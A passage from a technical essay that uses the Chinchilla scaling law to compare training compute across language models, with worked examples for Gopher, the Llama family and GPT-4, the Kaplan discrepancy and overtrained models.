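To find b for a real model, a forecaster puts the model's N and D into the formula to get R, uses R to calculate N* and D*, and divides 6N*D* by 6ND. E cancels because both runs have the same irreducible loss.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Along the line of compute-optimal runs, R is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α+β). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives this exponent as 0.178 for the replication's coefficients and 0.155 for the original ones. At 0.178, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, and a model whose reducible loss is 1% above the optimum for its compute has wasted more than 5% of that compute.

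There is also a shortcut. Let x be the model's size divided by the best size for its compute. Substituting this into the formula gives

b = [β/(α+β) × x^(−α) + α/(α+β) × x^β]^(−(α+β)/(αβ)).

The result depends only on x, so a model four times too large wastes the same share of its compute at any scale. If one takes 20 tokens per parameter as optimal, x is simply the square root of 20 divided by the model's own tokens per parameter. The replication's coefficients give:

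| Tokens per parameter | Times too large (x) | b | OOMs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 2.2 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

Moderate departures from the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters waste fairly little compute. A developer who trains on 5 tokens per parameter when the optimum is 20 loses only 0.07 OOMs of effective compute, so b changes little whether the true optimum is 16 or 25. The losses become serious when the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten or more, as it was for most of the largest models of 2020 to 2022.

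### Gopher and its contemporaries

For Gopher's 280B parameters and 300 billion tokens, the two terms with the replication's coefficients are

482.01/(280 × 10^9)^0.3478 = 0.050

2,085.43/(300 × 10^9)^0.3658 = 0.132.

R is 0.182. The token term makes up 72% of it, when it should be 49%, so Gopher was short of text. The compute-optimal run with the same R has an N* of 47 billion parameters and a D* of 885 billion tokens. It takes 6N*D* = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while 6ND for Gopher is 5.0 × 10^23, so b is 0.50. (DeepMind's own, more detailed count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10^23. Since b is a ratio, both numbers in it have to come from the same formula.)

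The next table applies the same steps to other large models of the period. Megatron-Turing NLG is a 530B model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and PaLM is a 540B model from Google.

| Model | N | D | 6ND (FLOP) | Compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) | b | b, original coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gopher | 280B | 300B | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
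| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530B | 270B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| PaLM | 540B | 780B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Physical compute can overstate the gap between models. Megatron-Turing NLG used 70% more training compute than Gopher, but because its developers put all of the increase into parameters, its compute-optimal equivalent is only 16% higher than Gopher's.

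Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the balance term is log10(1.00/0.50), or 0.30 OOMs. With the original coefficients, it is 0.45 OOMs. The 6ND formula adds another 0.07 OOMs for physical compute, but this is an artefact of the approximation, because DeepMind gave the two models the same compute budget.

The replication's coefficients predict that Chinchilla's loss is 0.026 below Gopher's, and the original ones predict 0.046. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a larger difference on the web pages in the Pile, 0.024 bits per byte, which is roughly 0.07 in the formula's units if a token averages four bytes. The test text isn't the training text, so the numbers needn't match exactly, but a measured gap this much larger than predicted is what one would expect if the better optimiser and the other changes to the recipe contributed a good part of it. Attributing Chinchilla's whole lead to rebalancing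 would make b for Gopher too low.

All these values of b are extrapolations. The largest fixed budget in the experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Gopher's was more than a hundred times that. Gopher's ratio of 1.1 tokens per parameter is also not far from the region below 0.4 where the formula broke down. It helps that the 400 runs covered many ratios, since a formula fitted to runs at a single ratio can predict runs at other ratios poorly, as *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its recommended split. Other formulas, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), may predict individual losses better.

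### Why Kaplan's rule favoured larger models

The developers of GPT-3 and Gopher chose this balance of parameters and tokens because the best evidence at the time, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, was that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. The conversion depends on whether that result was a mistake or a legitimate alternative, because Kaplan's law would give a different balance factor for every model.

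Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all its models, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the difference. They first reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one feature of the set-up after another. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell as follows:

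| Set-up | Exponent for optimal model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size (constant rate after warmup) | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of its compute count. The omission is around 10% for the larger models in these experiments but around 90% for the smallest, so small models appeared to use much less compute than they did. Kaplan's warmup, the phase at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. That is longer than the entire optimal run for some of the small models, which therefore needed extra text just to finish the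 warmup. Batch size caused a similar problem, because each training step used about half a million tokens, which left the smallest models with only a few hundred steps.

Each of these choices made small models appear to need many more tokens per parameter than large ones. In Porian's reproduction of the original set-up, the optimal ratio ranged from 8 to 1,536 depending on the budget. After all the corrections it stayed between 14 and 16.

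Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. Kaplan did not count embedding parameters, which make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a model with billions. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, recalculated everything without embeddings over Kaplan's range of small models, and fitted a new exponent. They got 0.78 with the replication's coefficients and 0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

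Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to the counting, while in Porian's sequence of corrections, counting the last layer closes less than half of the gap. The two papers differ partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan's team had already adjusted its exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 to allow for the batch size, and Pearce and Song started from the adjusted figure. Both papers nevertheless trace the error to small models, where embeddings and warmup have a large effect. A forecaster comparing models with billions of parameters therefore has no reason to use Kaplan's exponent to calculate b.

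### How much rebalancing is worth

Ho and colleagues calculated how much adopting Chinchilla's rule reduced the compute needed for training. For a range of compute budgets, they found the lowest loss attainable under Kaplan's law and then the compute needed to reach the same loss under Chinchilla's. The reduction was a factor of 1.75 (0.24 OOMs) at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a factor of 4 (0.60 OOMs) at the scale of PaLM. They stopped at PaLM because the developers of later models such as GPT-4 probably already knew about Chinchilla's law.

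The saving grows with scale because the model sizes recommended by the two rules diverge. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Chinchilla's of 0.50, the ratio between the sizes grows by a factor of 1.7 for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's scale, the sizes are still close. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Kaplan's rule gives 4.68B parameters at that budget and theirs gives 2.86B. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

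Factors of 1.75 and 4 are probably too high for the allocation alone. By the shortcut above, a model 1.7 times too large wastes about 10% of its compute, or 0.04 OOMs, whereas a factor of 1.75 is 0.24 OOMs. For PaLM, the b in the table implies that the best split would reduce compute by a factor of 1.7 with the replication's coefficients and 2.9 with the original ones. The difference may arise because Ho and colleagues took their target loss from Kaplan's formula, which OpenAI had fitted to different text. Their ratio can therefore include differences in the loss the formulas predict as well as in the best split.

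For the large models of 2020 to 2022, rebalancing was therefore worth about 0.2 to 0.6 OOMs. The lower half of that range is more likely, since with the replication's coefficients the gain is between 0.2 and 0.3 OOMs for GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher, and near 0.5 only for Megatron-Turing NLG, the least balanced of the four. When a model's N and D are public, a forecaster should calculate b for that model, and use the general range only when the token count is unknown. Many newer models also have a b well below 1, but because they were overtrained rather than undertrained.

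## Worked example: from 7B to 70B to GPT-4

The gap in training compute between a 7B and a 70B model is 2.0 OOMs if both follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and 1.0 if the developer trains both on the same text. From a 70B model to GPT-4 it is between 0.5 and 1.6 OOMs, depending on which 70B model the forecaster starts from. Physical compute is about 6ND, so the gap between any two models is

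log10(N₂/N₁) + log10(D₂/D₁).

A name such as "70B" supplies only the first term.

The table shows four versions of the step from 7B to 70B and three of the step from 70B to GPT-4. Most of the models come from Meta, which published N and D for its Llama family. For GPT-4, the table uses the leaked figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The last two columns compare compute-optimal equivalents instead of physical compute, first with the replication's coefficients for the Chinchilla formula and then with the original ones.

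| Step | Smaller model (FLOP) | Larger model (FLOP) | Physical gap (OOMs) | Equivalent gap, replication | Equivalent gap, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B to 70B, both at 20 tokens per parameter | 5.9 × 10^21 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Llama 1, 7B to 65B | 4.0 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.94 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
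| 70B at 20 tokens per parameter to GPT-4 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3 70B to GPT-4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The second decimal is there so that readers can check the arithmetic. The inputs don't justify that much precision, least of all for GPT-4.

### Two compute-optimal models

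At 20 tokens per parameter, a 7B model needs 140 billion tokens and a 70B model needs 1.4 trillion:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (140 × 10^9) = 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The ratio is 100, or 2 OOMs. With the replication's coefficients, the balance factor b is 1.00 for both models, so correcting for balance doesn't change the ratio.

Few real pairs of models fit this exactly, and even DeepMind's deviate slightly. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists a 7.1B version of Chinchilla trained on 199 billion tokens and the 70B version trained on 1.34 trillion, slightly below the usual figure of 1.4 trillion. The small model had 28 tokens per parameter and the large one had 19, so the larger run took 66 times the compute, a gap of 1.8 OOMs.

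### Llama 2: the same text for both sizes

Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, according to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*. With D equal, the second term of the gap is zero:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The physical gap is 1.0 OOM, half of what the parameter counts suggest to someone who assumes that tokens grow in proportion.

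Meta's hardware records provide a check on the 6ND estimate of 1.00 OOMs. Touvron and colleagues report 184,320 A100 GPU-hours for the 7B model and 1,720,320 for the 70B model, a ratio of 9.3, or 0.97 OOMs. Relative to the A100's peak speed, the two runs would have had utilisations of 41% and 43%, which is normal for training at this scale. One possible cause of the small shortfall is that attention comparisons, which 6ND leaves out, take up a larger share of the work in a narrow model than in a wide one.

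The balance correction widens the gap, because 2 trillion tokens is far more than a 7B model needs. With the replication's coefficients, the two terms of its reducible loss are

482.01/(7 × 10^9)^0.3478 = 0.182

2,085.43/(2 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.066.

R is 0.248, and 73% of it comes from the lack of parameters. A compute-optimal run would reach the same R with 19.6 billion parameters and 384 billion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so b is 0.54. For the 70B model the token term is the same, but the parameter term is only 0.081, which gives an R of 0.147. The compute-optimal run for that loss has 87 billion parameters and 1.58 trillion tokens and takes 8.25 × 10^23 FLOP, so b is 0.98. The gap between the two equivalents is a factor of 18:

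1.00 + log10(0.98/0.54) = 1.26 OOMs.

The correction has this sign because an overtrained small model gains little from its last tokens. If Meta had doubled the text for both models to 4 trillion tokens, physical compute would have doubled for each. By the formula, equivalent compute would have grown by a factor of 1.8 for the 70B model but only 1.4 for the 7B model, whose loss was by then limited mostly by its size.

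The size of this effect depends on how many tokens the 7B and 70B models are trained on. When both use the same number, the physical gap is always 1 OOM, but the equivalent gap is 0.9 OOMs at 300 billion tokens, 1.2 at 1.4 trillion, 1.3 at 2 trillion and 1.5 at 15 trillion. With unlimited text, the token terms vanish and the equivalent gap approaches 1 + α/β, or 1.95 OOMs, which is close to the 2 OOMs between compute-optimal models of these sizes.

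At 300 billion tokens, the equivalent gap is smaller than the physical one because the larger model has too few tokens for its size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists the 6.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3 as both trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the physical gap 1.4 OOMs. The 6.7B model had 45 tokens per parameter, which is only moderately high, while the 175B model had fewer than two, so the equivalent gap is 1.2 OOMs. The correction therefore doesn't always widen the gap between two models trained on the same amount of text.

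The original coefficients give a gap of 1.08 OOMs for Llama 2, because they put the optimum at around 66 tokens per parameter, which makes the 7B model look much less overtrained. The rounded exponents from the main text of the Chinchilla paper give a gap of 1.01 OOMs, so no correction would seem necessary.

The first Llama models are a mixed case. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 6.7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens for the "7B" model, and 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for the largest. The larger model has 9.7 times the parameters and 1.4 times the text, so the physical compute gap is 1.13 OOMs. From the names alone, a forecaster would have to guess where between 1 and 2 OOMs the gap lies.

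### Llama 3: heavy overtraining

Meta's next generation used more than seven times as much text. Meta (2024), announcing the 8B and 70B versions, wrote that it had trained both on up to 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, also gives about 15 trillion. The physical compute is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

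*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that compares many open models, lists the same 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an 8B Llama model. The physical gap is 0.94 OOMs, slightly less than for Llama 2 because the smaller model has 8 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

The 8B model had 1,875 tokens per parameter and the 70B model 214. A compute-optimal run could match the 8B model's predicted loss with 34 billion parameters, 645 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so b is 0.18. Meta spent more than five times the compute that the loss alone required, in exchange for a model a quarter of the size. For the 70B model b is 0.58. The equivalent gap is

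0.94 + log10(0.58/0.18) = 1.45 OOMs.

This happens to be close to the mistaken 1.5 that comes from adding half an OOM for "Chinchilla efficiency", but here the half OOM comes from the smaller model's overtraining. If Meta had trained the 8B model on 160 billion tokens and the 70B model on 1.4 trillion, that half OOM would disappear and the physical gap would be 1.9 OOMs.

Meta's statements support the direction of the correction but cast some doubt on its size. In its announcement, Meta wrote that larger models can match these small ones with less training compute, which is what a b below 1 means. It also wrote that both models kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of D, each doubling of the training text improves performance by the same amount. In the Chinchilla formula, however, the doubling from 7.5 to 15 trillion tokens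 lowers the 8B model's loss by only about a quarter as much as the doubling from 200 to 400 billion. Meta may have been describing benchmark scores, which needn't follow the loss. If the loss also improved log-linearly, b for the 8B model would be too low and the true gap would be closer to the physical one.

Meta's scaling experiments also suggest a smaller gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an extrapolated optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 41 tokens per parameter, compared with about 17 from the replication's coefficients. Taking 41 as the optimum for both smaller models and keeping the replication's exponents reduces the gap from 1.45 to about 1.36 OOMs. Extrapolation is also a risk, since 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the length of the longest run in the Chinchilla experiments.

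Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took almost the same physical compute, 7.2 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the formula gives Llama 2 70B an equivalent 0.8 OOMs higher. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists leaderboard scores for the base models of 18.25 for Llama 2 70B and 13.41 for Llama 3 8B, even though Meta had better data by the time it trained the 8B model. On MMLU the two are about level, with 69.4% for the fine-tuned 8B model in Meta's tests and 68.9% for the base version of Llama 2 70B. So physical compute alone doesn't capture a real difference between these models on at least one measure, and the newer recipe offsets some of that difference on MMLU.

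Two models of the same size can differ more in physical compute than Llama 3 8B and 70B do. *UberWeb* lists an 8B model from the data company DatologyAI trained on 1 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion, a compute gap of 1.6 OOMs. Qwen3-8B took twice as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B.

### From 70B to GPT-4

With the reported figures, GPT-4 has four times the active parameters of a 70B model. Llama 2 70B had 2 trillion tokens, so GPT-4 had 6.5 times the text:

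log10(280/70) + log10(13/2) = 0.60 + 0.81 = 1.41 OOMs.

Correcting for balance hardly matters here. GPT-4's ratio of 46 tokens per parameter is somewhat above the optimum, so its b is 0.91, compared with 0.98 for Llama 2 70B. The equivalent gap is 1.38 OOMs.

Llama 3 70B had slightly more text than GPT-4, so the second term is negative:

log10(280/70) + log10(13/15) = 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54 OOMs.

Its b of 0.58 is well below GPT-4's, which raises the equivalent gap to 0.74. From July 2023 to April 2024, the physical compute gap between Meta's 70B model and GPT-4 shrank from a factor of 26 to 3.5, although the name "70B" stayed the same.

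The figures for the two steps can be added if the same 70B model ends the first step and starts the second. From Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, the total is 2.4 OOMs in physical compute and 2.6 in equivalents. From Llama 3 8B, the totals are 1.5 and 2.2, and from a compute-optimal 7B model, both are between 3.5 and 3.6. Adding the first step for compute-optimal models (2.0 OOMs) to the second step for Llama 3 (0.54) gives 2.5, which doesn't match any actual sequence of models because the two steps use different 70B models.

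Applying the Chinchilla formula to GPT-4 also treats it as an ordinary 280B model. The formula was fitted to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model gets some benefit from the experts that a given token doesn't pass through, or developers wouldn't include them. This benefit is part of the recipe, so it belongs in the multiplier m, not N.

### The error of using GPT-4's total parameters

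The figure people remember for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion parameters, the total in the leak that The Decoder summarised. A forecaster who takes GPT-4 for a dense, compute-optimal model of that size would assume 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10^12) × (36 × 10^12) = 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

That estimate puts GPT-4 2.8 OOMs above a compute-optimal 70B model, while the reported figures put it 1.6 OOMs above. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is too high by a factor of 18. Counting total instead of active parameters accounts for a factor of 6.4 (0.81 OOMs), and assuming 36 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion accounts for a factor of 2.8 (0.44 OOMs).

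The reported hardware rules this out. OpenAI is said to have trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s in about 95 days. A run 18 times as large would have taken more than four and a half years on the same hardware. The assumed compute is also close to the estimate for Grok-3, a 2025 model.

Using the total parameter count with the correct token count is a smaller error, but it still puts the gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 at 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.4.

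Dividing GPT-4's 1.8 trillion total parameters by Llama 2 70B's 70 billion gives 26, or 1.41 OOMs, which matches the physical gap between the two models only by coincidence. Using total instead of active parameters overstates the gap by a factor of 6.4, while ignoring training tokens understates it by a factor of 6.5, so the two errors nearly cancel. For Llama 3 70B, the same method still gives 1.41 OOMs, but the physical gap is 0.54.

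The error can be larger for other mixture-of-experts models. Trinity Large, in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion total parameters but only 13 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its compute by 1.5 OOMs.

### How far GPT-4's uncertain figures move the result

The evidence suggests that GPT-4's physical training compute was about 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap is then 1.1 to 1.7 OOMs from Llama 2 70B and 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs from Llama 3 70B. Both ranges are 0.6 OOMs wide, but the uncertainty matters more for Llama 3 70B, because GPT-4 might have used anywhere from 1.6 times to more than six times as much compute.

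Other accounts of GPT-4 fall within this range. George Hotz's account, with 440 billion active parameters, would put GPT-4 1.6 OOMs above Llama 2 70B and 0.7 above Llama 3 70B in physical compute. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3. If OpenAI reached that target, GPT-4 would have used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two gaps would be nearly the same.

A factor-of-two error in either N or D changes the physical gap by 0.30 OOMs. The equivalent gap is more sensitive to N than to D. Halving N lowers it by 0.37 and doubling N raises it by 0.34, while halving D lowers it by 0.26 and doubling D raises it by 0.23. According to the formula, GPT-4 was trained on more text than was optimal for its size, so extra parameters would have helped it more than extra tokens.

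The reported 13 trillion tokens include repeated passes over the same text, which probably teach a model less than new text would. If half of the tokens were repeats that taught GPT-4 nothing, its equivalent would be 0.26 OOMs lower. That assumption is extreme, so 0.26 OOMs is a rough upper bound on the effect. In the other direction, The Decoder mentions a further 2 trillion tokens of fine-tuning for image input, which would add about 0.06 OOMs of physical compute if GPT-4 used all of its active parameters on them.

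The hardware estimate limits these errors. If 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP is about right, N and D can't both be too high, because their product is fixed. A GPT-4 with 140 billion active parameters and 26 trillion tokens would have an equivalent of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is an equivalent gap of 1.2 OOMs from Llama 2 70B. With 560 billion active parameters and 6.5 trillion tokens, the equivalent would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the gap 1.4 OOMs. So if the hardware figures hold, a fourfold error in the size of GPT-4 matters less than a twofold error in its total compute.

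The inputs for Llama are much more certain, though not perfectly consistent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, while the Llama 2 paper gives 2.0 trillion. Using the lower figure would widen the step to GPT-4 by 0.05 OOMs but leave the physical gap between the 7B and 70B versions unchanged, because it applies to both.

### These figures hold the recipe fixed

Every gap in the table is calculated on the assumption that the two models share a training recipe. That is nearly true within one generation of Llama, at least for pre-training, but false between Meta's models and OpenAI's. The size of the difference is unknown because OpenAI has not published its methods.

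The unit of D, the token, also changes between models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, an average token of English text is 3.17 characters long with the Llama 2 tokeniser and 3.94 with the Llama 3 tokeniser. Two trillion Llama 2 tokens therefore hold as much English text as 1.6 trillion Llama 3 tokens. This doesn't affect physical compute, because a chip does the same work for a short token as for a long one, but the Chinchilla formula has no term for token length.

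Meta's published test results suggest how much the recipe can matter. They cover the fine-tuned Llama 3 models, including a 405B version, and a GPT-4 release from January 2024:

On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scores 83.6%, GPT-4 85.1% and Llama 3 405B 87.3%. GPT-4 scores lower than Llama 3 70B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (41.4% against 46.7%), and on the mathematics test MATH (64.5% against 68.0%). If the training recipes were equal, GPT-4 should lead Llama 3 70B on all three tests, because it used 3.5 times as much physical compute.

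The 405B model helps quantify this because it shares most of its recipe with the 70B model. It took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 0.8 OOMs more than Llama 3 70B in physical compute and 1.0 more in equivalents. GPT-4 scores between the two models on MMLU and below both on GPQA and MATH. Measured in compute with Llama 3's recipe, GPT-4 is therefore less than 1 OOM above Llama 3 70B on MMLU and below it on the other two tests. The January 2024 release may also differ from the March 2023 GPT-4 that the leaked training figures refer to, and post-training could account for part of any of these differences.

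## How much the answer depends on the scaling law

According to *Skaling*, the largest run used to fit the Chinchilla formula took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3 70B took about 500 times as much and GPT-4 probably 1,700 times, so every balance factor in the worked example is an extrapolation. The step from Llama 2 7B to 70B ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 OOMs, depending on the published fit. The step between two models trained on 20 tokens per parameter stays at 2.0 OOMs whichever law one uses.

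### What an error in loss is worth in compute

Researchers judge a scaling law by how closely it predicts the loss of runs left out of the fit, and state the error as a percentage of the loss. These percentages look small because most of the loss is irreducible. With the replication's coefficients, the predicted loss is 2.06 for Llama 2 7B and 1.96 for Llama 2 70B, a difference of 5%. A law that is 5% off for one of the two models could therefore predict the same loss for both.

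For small errors, the conversion is

error in OOMs ≈ error in loss / (0.41 × R),

where R is the model's reducible loss and 0.41 is the exponent 0.178 from the Chinchilla formula times the natural logarithm of 10. An error of 0.7% in the loss, which is good by the standards of this literature, comes to 0.14 OOMs for Llama 2 7B, 0.23 for Llama 2 70B and 0.39 for GPT-4. The same percentage costs more for a better model because less reducible loss is left.

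The equivalent gap depends only on the ratio of the two reducible losses, so an error that multiplies both losses by the same factor cancels. An error that mainly affects one model changes the gap directly.

### Overtrained models

Few current models follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected parameter and token counts from developers' reports on 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning) in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. The median dense model was trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1B parameters, 1,040 between 1B and 10B, and 210 between 10B and 100B. In a typical comparison, the 7B model was therefore trained at about 50 times the recommended ratio and the 70B model at about 10 times. At these medians, the two models are 1.3 OOMs apart in physical compute and, by the Chinchilla formula, about 1.65 OOMs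 apart in equivalents.

The best early evidence that a scaling law can describe such models comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets and at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. At each fixed ratio, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute. The exponent was nearly the same at every ratio, so overtraining made the loss higher by a constant factor but didn't change how fast it fell. In symbols,

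L = E + f(M) × C^(−η),

where M is the number of tokens per parameter, η is the common exponent and f depends on M alone. From small runs, they predicted the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much compute as all the small ones together.

If two models have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, M, then f(M) cancels, and the equivalent gap equals the physical gap whatever the coefficients are. For models with different ratios, the evidence is weaker when a ratio is very high or very low. The highest ratio in these experiments, 640, is well below the current median for models with 1B to 10B parameters, and Llama 3 8B has a ratio of 1,875. Newer experiments reach such ratios only with models of a few hundred million parameters. At the low end, Gadre and colleagues found that runs with 5 tokens per parameter deviated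 from the trend.

Their paper gives Llama 2 7B a "token multiplier" of 290, meaning 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio. The figure is easy to misread as 290 times the recommended ratio, which would give a balance factor b of 0.09 instead of 0.54, an error of 0.8 OOMs.

The balance factor also treats most of an overtrained model's extra compute as wasted, which is true only if each model gets one answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes the compute used to run the model. At 2N FLOP per token, a 7B model can make ten attempts at a problem with the compute a 70B model uses for one. If one correct attempt is enough, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises far above 20. The paper's models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the advantage depends on having a way to recognise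 the correct attempt. When one correct attempt is enough and can be recognised, an equivalent gap calculated from loss overstates the distance between an overtrained 7B model and a 70B model run with the same compute.

### When parameters and tokens interact

The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for parameters and tokens, so doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. *Skaling*, by a team at Meta, tests this on 404 runs from the public Farseer collection, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. In these runs, extra text lowered the loss more in large models than in small ones.

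To allow for this, the team adds one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k equal to 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs that Meta trained itself. For models both larger and trained on more text than any in the fit, the average error on SK-Grid was 5.17% with the additive formula and 0.70% with the coupled one. By the conversion above, the additive formula's error covers the whole step from 7B to 70B, while the coupled formula's error is about 0.2 OOMs. On Farseer, the same error barely changed, from 2.46% to 2.31%. These two tests use only three and seven runs. In the larger tests, where only the parameters or only the tokens lay outside the fitted range, the coupled formula cut the error by more than half on both sets.

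The additive formula errs in one direction for models trained on very few or very many tokens for their size, and in the other direction for models whose parameter and token counts are both small or both large. These errors won't cancel in a comparison between a heavily overtrained 7B model and a better balanced 70B one.

Huang and colleagues, using their own models of 60 to 271 million parameters, also found that an additive fit leaves about three times the error of a coupled one. But on the original Chinchilla runs, the interaction is much weaker (k is about 0.77), and the coupled formula predicts no better overall than the additive one. The Meta team thinks part of the difference comes from how carefully each group tuned the learning rate and batch size for each run. Nobody has published a value of k for Llama or GPT-4.

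The scaling laws disagree most about the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's compute, the additive fit to Farseer gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled fit and two estimates that assume no formula give 20 to 40. Llama 3 70B, with 214 tokens per parameter, had too little text if the optimum is 380, and five to ten times too much if it is 20 to 40. The paper describes this as extrapolating one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the largest run in the Farseer grid took 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude below GPT-4's compute. As compute grows by four orders of magnitude, the coupled formula's optimal ratio falls to about a third of its initial value on the Farseer runs but doubles on the SK-Grid runs. It would be premature to replace the rule of 20 tokens per parameter with either result.

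For the conversion, the damage is smaller than these ratios suggest. Two runs with the same loss have the same sum inside the brackets, so k and E both drop out of the compute-optimal equivalent. The earlier formulas for N* and D* still hold with the new coefficients, and the equivalent gap between two models is

(1/α + 1/β) × log10(S₁/S₂), with S = A/N^α + B/D^β.

The coupling matters only because fitting k changes A, B, α and β. The next table applies this expression to the steps from the worked example, using the published coefficients from six fits. The papers round their coefficients, so the last digit of each result is uncertain by about one.

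| Fit | 7B to 70B, both at 20 tokens per parameter | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Llama 3, 8B to 70B | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, replication | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Chinchilla runs, original | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Farseer, additive | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
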